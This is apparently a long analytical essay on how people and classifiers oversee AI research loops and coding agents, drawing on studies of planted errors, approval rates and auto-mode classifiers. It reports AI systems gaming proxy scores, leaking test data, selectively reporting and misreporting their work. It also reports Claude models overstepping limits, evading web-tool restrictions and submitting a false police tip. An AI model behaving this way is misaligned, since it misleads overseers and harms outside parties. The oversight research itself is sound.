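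### The faults that nobody found

These four cases cannot give a detection rate. They are in the record because someone noticed the fault and someone published it, and the number of faults that went unnoticed or unpublished is unknown.

Known cases also make such faults seem more conspicuous than they usually are. Suppose 10 faults produce absurdly high scores and 100 produce modest gains, and people find 90 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. They will find 14 faults, 9 of them conspicuous. Conspicuous faults will then make up nearly two thirds of the known cases but only 9 per cent of all faults.

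Publication also affects which cases we know about. Sakana's fault became public because outsiders found it, and Zhang and colleagues chose to describe theirs in an appendix. A company that finds a faulty score in an internal loop can fix it and tell nobody. The known cases may therefore reflect who releases code and writes up failures as much as which loops go wrong.

A better way to estimate how often agents game a score is to score every run twice and hide the second score from the agent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of attempts by three frontier models to optimise GPU kernels and algorithms. The agents see only a proxy score that takes little compute, while the researchers also test the code on held-out real tasks. The comparison includes attempts that would never have aroused suspicion. Measuring how often a human reviewer would notice the gaming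 requires a separate test, in which reviewers check work with known faults.

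## Whether reviewers find the error: summaries, logs and code

Several teams have given reviewers research with known errors and counted how many the reviewers found. Reviewers who saw only an AI-written paper did badly. Language models did much better once they could also search the code and the logs, which record a run step by step.

There is less evidence about people, and it conflicts. In a small experiment on an AI-written paper, people with the code but no AI help found almost none of the planted errors, and people with an AI assistant found more. In a much larger experiment on human-written studies, teams that used AI found fewer serious errors than teams that did not.

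### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the underlying language models' training data. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject".

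To test for poor benchmark choice, the researchers listed 20 datasets under meaningless names, with the best known score on each, and asked each system to choose four. The easy datasets had the high scores, so a system biased towards flattering results would favour them. AI Scientist v2 had this bias. It made 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers hid the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty, and in 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

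Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information from the test data, so the test no longer measures performance on new data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80 or 70 per cent, and a much higher score would suggest that the model had been trained on the test labels.

Neither system trained on the test data, but AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it used only part of the dataset or made up its own. Agent Laboratory also did this in two runs, and neither resulting paper mentioned it.

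To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers defined two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently reported the higher measure. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure whenever the instructions listed it first, and AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures in 30 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the set-up.

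The test for selective reporting showed that the systems sometimes use test scores to choose between experiments. They should choose on training and validation results and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidates whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test scores, then reversed only the test scores. The share of trials in which AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results rose from zero to 49 per cent. For Agent Laboratory, it rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

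This last fault is the closest of the four to an objective error, because the score that guides the loop rewards good luck on the test data. A person could read every paper the system wrote without learning that it worked this way.

### Detection from the paper and from the full record

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. The model's instructions named the fault to look for and described its signs.

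| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when given all the material.

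Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers built the test. Real leaks were too rare, so they created some by editing a project's code to mix test data into the training data and changing the logs to match. They do not describe changing the project's paper. If it stayed the same, no reviewer could have found the leak by reading it. Real leaks can be just as invisible in a paper, so the test is realistic, but for leakage it mainly confirms that reviewers cannot detect an error from a paper that shows no sign of it.

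The published results also combine logs and code. Luo and colleagues credit the code with exposing leaks and the logs with exposing selective reporting. That makes sense, but readers cannot confirm it from the table.

A false alarm rate of 30 per cent is a serious problem when faults are uncommon. If 10 projects in 100 are faulty, the model flags about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct. Checking only the 35 flagged projects is less work than checking all 100, but the two faulty projects the model missed go through.

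Newer models are better at finding errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a system that investigates one hypothesis per round and saves the state of its agents and code at every step. They took 50 claims from one of its reports, made 25 of them false, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of flagged claims that were false, was 0.965 with the saved record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the model's verdicts were close to useless without the record.

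Like AutoResearchClaw's number check, this audit tests only whether a report matches its record, so it would miss an objective error that the loop had recorded and reported accurately.

### People looking for known errors

Queen and colleagues also tested people. They had an AI system write a paper about an unfinished DiscoveryAgent run on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. They had already discarded the easiest candidate errors, duplicates, and any that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed.

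Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code, with keyword search but no AI tools. The other four also had the saved record and an audit agent, an AI assistant that could search the record and answer questions about it but could not change anything.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran a much larger experiment on social science studies by human researchers. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce a published result, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The errors were real and already known to the organisers. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or code themselves.

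| Group | Reviewers | Time | Known or major errors found, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen: paper and code | 4 people | 1 hour | 0.25 of 36 |
| Queen: also the record and an audit agent | 4 people | 1 hour | 3.50 of 36 |
| Brodeur: no AI | 33 teams | 7 hours | 1.70 major errors |
| Brodeur: AI-assisted | 35 teams | 7 hours | 0.74 major errors |
| Brodeur: AI-led | 35 teams | 7 hours | 0.23 major errors |

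The four people without AI help found one planted error between them. The audit agent raised the average fourteenfold, but each person using it still found only about 10 per cent of the errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that human peer reviewers in earlier studies found a quarter to a third of inserted errors. The figures here may be lower partly because the easy errors were removed.

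The evidence is weak because each group had only four people. Even if everyone with the audit agent had beaten everyone without it, a standard rank test would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. The groups also differed in two ways, because only one had the record and an AI assistant. A third group with an ordinary coding assistant and no record would help separate the two effects.

The false alarm rate is unclear too. Only 1 of the 21 problems the first group reported matched a planted error, compared with 14 of 33 for the second. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because a paper written by an AI system may well have faults that nobody planted.

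The two experiments had conflicting results on AI help. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the AI-assisted teams found less than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, 1.40 compared with 1.00, but that could be chance. False detections did not differ significantly between the groups.

The most obvious explanation is that ChatGPT in 2024 was much weaker than the tools of 2026. The tasks also differ. Checking whether a paper's claim matches a log is largely a search problem, while spotting that a researcher merged two datasets wrongly requires understanding the study. Even with current tools, AI might help less with the second kind of work, which is closer to finding an objective error. Nobody has repeated the larger experiment with current models.

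An audit can also be wrong. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, the audit agent withdrew its claim of an error after one participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a similar case from a project that reproduced conference papers. The organisers withdrew an accusation against one paper after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

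### What each kind of material leaves out

A summary omits most details by design. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. The messages were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader could not use the level of detail as a warning.

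When an agent departed from its plan, its report also tended to describe the work as closer to the plan than it was. This matters more than the omissions, because a reviewer most needs an accurate report when the work has departed from the plan. These were ordinary programming sessions, though, and research agents with a fixed report format may report more accurately.

Some errors are omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the systems may also have raised many false alarms.

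Code contains details that a summary leaves out, but reviewers find them only if they read the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code, and one wrote that this was the only respect in which AI had surpassed some very good human reviewers.

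Reviewers cannot tell from code alone what happened when it ran. *Beyond the Text* (2026) separates mismatches that are visible in the code from those that appear only when a reviewer compares the paper's claims with the program's output. For example, a script might compute accuracy correctly and print 71 per cent, while the paper reports 81 per cent.

Logs fill that gap if they are complete and the reviewer can find the relevant lines. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents ignored explicit instructions about logging in their own programs 67 per cent of the time. The surrounding software can keep a more dependable record because it doesn't need the agent's cooperation. The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment show what can happen when an agent can edit the code that writes the log.

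Outside reviewers often have no logs. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83 per cent of AI scientist systems release their code, but only 38 per cent release the traces of their runs and the random seeds needed to repeat them.

How the records are organised also matters. Queen and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on a general coding agent that kept its records in one large, unstructured folder. They had deleted the report's warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors missed the deletion, although the evidence was still in the folder, scattered across separate experiments.

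A better display can help human reviewers. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 participants answered questions about what coding agents had done and where the agents had gone wrong. They answered faster and more accurately with a visual display of the trace than with the ordinary logs. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier user studies in which an interface built for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

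How reviewers are told to review can matter as much as what they are given to read. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested the same coding agent with two kinds of review on machine-learning papers containing 180 planted errors. The agent caught 73 per cent of the errors with a structured review and 34 per cent with a free-form one. On a second set of papers, from astrophysics, it caught 61 and 29 per cent. Whether people would gain as much from a structured review is unknown.

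### Tracing a data leak

DiscoveryAgent produced a real leak of test data during its protein work. Queen and colleagues had withheld part of a public benchmark for the final test and told the system not to fetch it. An audit agent later found that the system was using stored predictions from a download of the withheld data, and identified the round in which the download happened.

Such a leak is hard to see because the higher score looks like ordinary progress after adding a new source of information. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of new examples right and 100 per cent of those whose answers it has already seen. If a third of the test examples have leaked, its score is ⅓ × 100 + ⅔ × 70 = 80 per cent, a ten-point gain.

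| Material | What the reviewer would find | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | "Adding stored predictions raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent" | Nothing suspicious |
| Code | A line that loads a file of predictions | The result depends on this file |
| Log | An earlier command that downloaded the file from the benchmark's website | The file came from outside the permitted data |
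| Data | A third of the test examples also appear in the file | The test is contaminated |
| New run without the file | Accuracy falls back to 70 per cent | The leak probably accounts for the gain |

The reviewer would need the log to learn where the file came from, and the list of test examples to confirm the overlap. The code alone was enough to reveal the leaks that Luo and colleagues planted, because the program itself put test data into the training set.

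After the audit located the download, Queen and colleagues restored the system to its state at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. Without a dated record, they would have had to guess which results the leak had affected. A leak also occurred with Kosmos, a rival system, which they excluded from the same comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

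The label-flipping method could serve as an automatic check that requires no reading. If 20 per cent of the test labels are flipped, a score of 95 per cent is a strong sign of leakage. But the check would miss a model that copied its answers from a download of the original benchmark. The original labels disagree with the flipped ones, so that model would score exactly 80 per cent, the same as a model that predicted every original label correctly without cheating.

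### Reading the analyser's report in semi-pilot mode

A semi-pilot reviewer in SAGA has the optimisation results and the analyser's report, but not the scoring code or a full log. The coin-toss accuracy of a 2025 model reading papers is weak evidence of how well a chemist would do here. But the chemist, like the model, has to rely on what someone else chose to include.

The analyser works from the loop's own objectives and scores. If a toxicity function measures the wrong property, the analyser can correctly report that predicted toxicity has fallen even though actual toxicity may not have. It may question the objectives, but language models tend to miss the same things as each other. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that nine model judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

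This dependence can reduce the share of errors caught. For example, if the report includes the revealing fact for 60 per cent of errors, and the reviewer notices it in 60 per cent of those cases, the reviewer catches 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of errors. If the analyser and the reviewer each examined the raw material and independently caught 60 per cent, together they would catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 per cent.

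In one DiscoveryAgent run, a computational biologist steered the system between rounds, with access to each round's report and to an audit agent. In round 3, the system tried to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from a common ancestor by duplication, by matching the first letters of their names. This put every gene whose name began with "CD" in one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined the round's conclusion. An audit after the run found the mistake. Most biologists would have objected to the matching rule at once if they had seen it.

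Summaries are still useful because nobody can read everything a loop produces. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their research agents produced in a few weeks. An analyser can examine every candidate and find patterns that a person reading ten would probably miss. If 2 per cent of 1,000 molecules share a defect, the analyser has 20 examples. A person who reads ten at random has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing the two or more needed to notice a pattern. *Insights Generator* (2026) applies this idea to agents' logs, giving experts a report on the failures in a large collection of runs.

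The reply is strongest for rare defects, but errors in the objective often become common. An optimiser that gains from a fault in the score will produce more and more candidates that exploit it. If 80 per cent of the top molecules share a defect, a chemist who opens ten will almost certainly see it several times. The analyser can count the defect more accurately, but only if it recognises the shared feature as a defect. For this kind of error, looking directly at a few of the best candidates may be more useful than a thorough report on all of them.

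Giving reviewers particular questions to answer might also help them find errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. The group that had to consider the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and a group that worked through "what if" questions overlooked them most. The effect was modest, and the tasks involved writing, not research. A semi-pilot reviewer could still consider the analyser's assumptions about each score.

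No published study seems to have compared co-pilot, semi-pilot and autopilot modes on planted objective errors, so nobody can yet estimate d for any of them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposed the basic method, which is to slip deliberate mistakes into AI output and see whether users notice. A team could do this with SAGA by removing an objective from some runs, reversing the sign of a scoring function in others and leaving the rest sound. Scientists would then supervise the runs in each mode. The sound runs would show how often reviewers change objectives that had nothing wrong with them, and the autopilot runs would show how many of the planted errors the loop corrects by itself.

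## Approving every action: evidence from coding agents

There is much more data on how people respond to repeated approval requests from coding agents than from research loops, where there is very little. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic has released figures on how people answered those prompts, and the results of an experiment in which paid testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands mixed in with ordinary ones.

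Each approval prompt covers a single action, which is much smaller than a set of objectives in SAGA or a stage in AutoResearchClaw. The case for approving individual actions is strongest when an action is hard to reverse and affects people outside the experiment. The case is much weaker for errors in the objective, because a loop can pursue a bad objective through individually harmless steps.

### How users answer the prompts

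Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93 per cent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither article gives the number of prompts or the period that its percentage covers.

The figures also leave out the many actions that no longer trigger a prompt. As of June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

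Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, released in February 2026, used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights that use of full automatic approval increased with experience, from about 20 per cent of the time among people with fewer than 50 sessions to above 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones.

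Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something looks unusual. That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while users who approve every action can stop it by refusing approval. The data don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

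The trend may also arise because the most experienced users wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic drew the approval data from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged roughly five a day. Anthropic also notes that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

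An approval rate does not measure how well a reviewer identifies bad requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 30 of them deserve refusal. A careful reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 per cent, but catches only about one of the bad ones. If only 5 requests were bad, a 97 per cent approval rate would mean that the reviewer had refused at least 25 sound ones.

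Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for that. Its rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also weak evidence, since newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do push back on some kinds of request. A rejected plan did not necessarily contain an error, since the user may have wanted an extra step or changed their mind. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for co-pilot mode, because a plan is closer to an objective in SAGA than a shell command is. A scientist might read three proposed objectives even if they would approve a hundred file operations without reading them.

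### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Testing whether people check approval requests requires giving them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Anthropic later tested the automatic classifier used in Claude Code's "auto mode" on the same commands.

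The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both blocked and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
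| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' measured detection rate, d in the gate-value model, was 0.136. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent, so adding them to the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that fall may come from differences between people, because testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Even if session length caused the whole fall, cutting the number of prompts might restore the early rate, but approval would still be a poor gate because reviewers would miss about 83 per cent of dangerous commands.

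People working on their own projects would probably do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Some testers may also have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Anthropic does not report how often either side of this comparison raised false alarms, and it has a commercial interest in auto mode. I trust the direction of the result far more than the size of the gap.

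Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Of the manual approval sessions that its safety system flagged between May and June, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of flagged auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't establish which mode had the lower rate overall. If the system flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be 0.063 per cent for manual approval and 0.072 per cent for auto mode.

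### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Fewer requests should reduce it, but a well-rested reviewer may still assume that the agent knows what it is doing. This automation bias can affect even the first request. The testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that fatigue was not the only problem, although they may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work.

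In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a broader, three-part argument that overseeing agents damages the abilities needed to oversee them.

- Constant requests push people into fast, habitual judgement, and they find it hard to switch back to careful thinking when a request needs it.
- People who delegate the underlying work lose practice at it and become worse at recognising mistakes. This extends what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that operators are least prepared to take over just when a capable system fails.
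- Companies may use approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which would make careful review rarer still.

The evidence for these parts is uneven. As evidence of habitual approval, Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues. That study found experienced developers relying on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's planted commands now provide more direct evidence.

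Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research about other tasks for their evidence on loss of skill. They cite one experiment, which they describe as initial evidence, that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from supervising a research loop, and a change in brain connectivity does not by itself show that someone has become worse at finding errors.

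The training feedback loop is a hypothesis that draws on findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Mitchell and colleagues do not show an agent adapting to a tired reviewer, but they propose checking for this by tracking whether an agent's style changes as the reviewer shows more signs of fatigue.

### Fewer gates, chosen by risk

Claude Code's auto mode is one attempt to reserve checks for actions that could do real damage. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. The agent can read and search files freely, because this changes nothing. It can edit files inside the project folder, because people can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, go to the classifier unless the user has allowed them with a narrow rule.

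The classifier is a language model that compares each action with the user's instructions and a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person.

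In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, this system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

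In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could not find a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this and was worth the drawbacks. The March article calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reviews every action carefully, and both articles recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

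Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar limits on what an agent may do without permission. For consequential actions, they suggest that the interface show several options, so the person has to choose among them rather than accept or reject one.

They also propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer see how the changes fit together, which helps in spotting mistakes in an experiment. But it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent, and reviewers may skim a large batch if it is tedious to read.

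Mitchell and colleagues do not test these proposals. Users' willingness to reject plans gives some support for reviewing work in larger units, but users review plans before the work is done and batches afterward. AutoResearchClaw scored lower under step-by-step approval, but a script gave the approvals, so this result does not settle the question either.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors in an agent's output. If the reviewer missed them, that would trigger a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

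### The police tip and other actions on real websites

The case for approving individual actions is much stronger when an agent can reach people who never agreed to be part of the experiment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, describes several such cases. Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that could not complete a task as given worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped.

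In the best-known case, an automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a message from a supposed witness who recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street mentioned on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect.

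Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. An approval gate limited to the listed actions would therefore probably have let the tip through. A gate on everything the agent sent to outside websites would have held the tip until someone read it, and that person would have needed only seconds to refuse it. At that hour the process might have had to wait until morning, which seems a minor delay for a run of example tasks.

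In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted forms several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction could work only if the model correctly identified the final click. An approval gate would have to block every submission in software, regardless of the model's prediction.

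The reviewer also needs to know where an action will take effect. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. A reviewer who saw only a request to "submit form" would have had good reason to approve it, whereas seeing the web address would have revealed the problem.

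Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The company had been reviewing transcripts of its evaluations since July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Reviewing a log can uncover such an action only after it has happened.

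The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This was partly luck, since Anthropic did not control the filter. Anthropic stopped the testing process once it had found the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

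Anthropic responded mainly by removing the opportunity for such behaviour. It dropped some evaluations, moved others offline, restricted its web tools and built software to detect and block similar behaviour. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For a research loop that doesn't need the live web, removing access is better than having a person approve each request. A loop that orders chemicals, books time on an instrument or contacts other laboratories cannot work entirely offline, so an approval gate on outgoing actions makes more sense.

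In a hypothetical run of 2,000 actions, only 20 send anything outside the experiment. If each approval takes a minute, checking every action takes more than 33 hours, while checking only those 20 takes 20 minutes. The reviewer is also much more likely to stay alert with the shorter list.

The US government has addressed the delay in reporting. On the day Anthropic released its findings, officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

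### Harmless steps towards a bad objective

None of this helps much if the agent is improving the wrong score. Suppose a team asks for molecules with high predicted activity but forgets to require that they can be synthesized. The agent writes a scoring function, runs a search, saves the best molecules and drafts a report. Every step stays inside the project, and the team can undo it. A reviewer can therefore be right to approve each step as safe, even though the result is useless.

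Checking actions against the user's instructions does not help either, because the instructions contain the error. Each step matches what the user asked for, so a better classifier would approve the whole sequence with more confidence.

Sorting actions by reversibility can direct attention away from errors in the objective. Under auto mode's tiers, an edit to scoring code inside the project folder needs no approval and bypasses the classifier. An edit of this kind gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 its false perfect score. Version control can restore the old code, but it can't recover the computing time the loop used on the faulty score.

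Some companies already run loops this way. Anthropic names Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, as a customer whose agents work overnight to raise evaluation metrics and return finished code for review in the morning. The classifier can stop such an agent from deleting a database, but whoever chose the metric has to judge whether it is worth raising, as does the morning reviewer if the review covers more than the code.

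The two kinds of fault overlap somewhat. DiscoveryAgent's data leak began when the system downloaded predictions based on withheld test data. A gate on web requests could have stopped the download before it contaminated the measurement, if the reviewer had recognised the source. Action approval can catch an objective error that enters through one conspicuous step, but when an objective is missing, there is no such step for a reviewer to reject.

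### A two-week wait between models

At the other extreme, a pause can apply to a whole generation of AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. He also announced that Anthropic would try a short version itself. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

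In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days so that a new model does not immediately start work on the next one. He says that Anthropic may make its own wait longer.

The two-week wait resembles an approval gate because one part of the work stops. But in the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the wait ends after a fixed time, with no mention of a person's decision. Whether people catch any problems depends on what they examine during the wait. For instance, they could test whether the new model games scores more often than the old one before giving it thousands of experiments to run.

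Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, which he calls optimistic, so the waits would add at most 84 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses an existing forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

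That estimate is about speed. A short delay could still be valuable if people used it to find a serious fault, but they would have to find it much faster than Anthropic noticed the false police tip, which took five times as long as the new delay.
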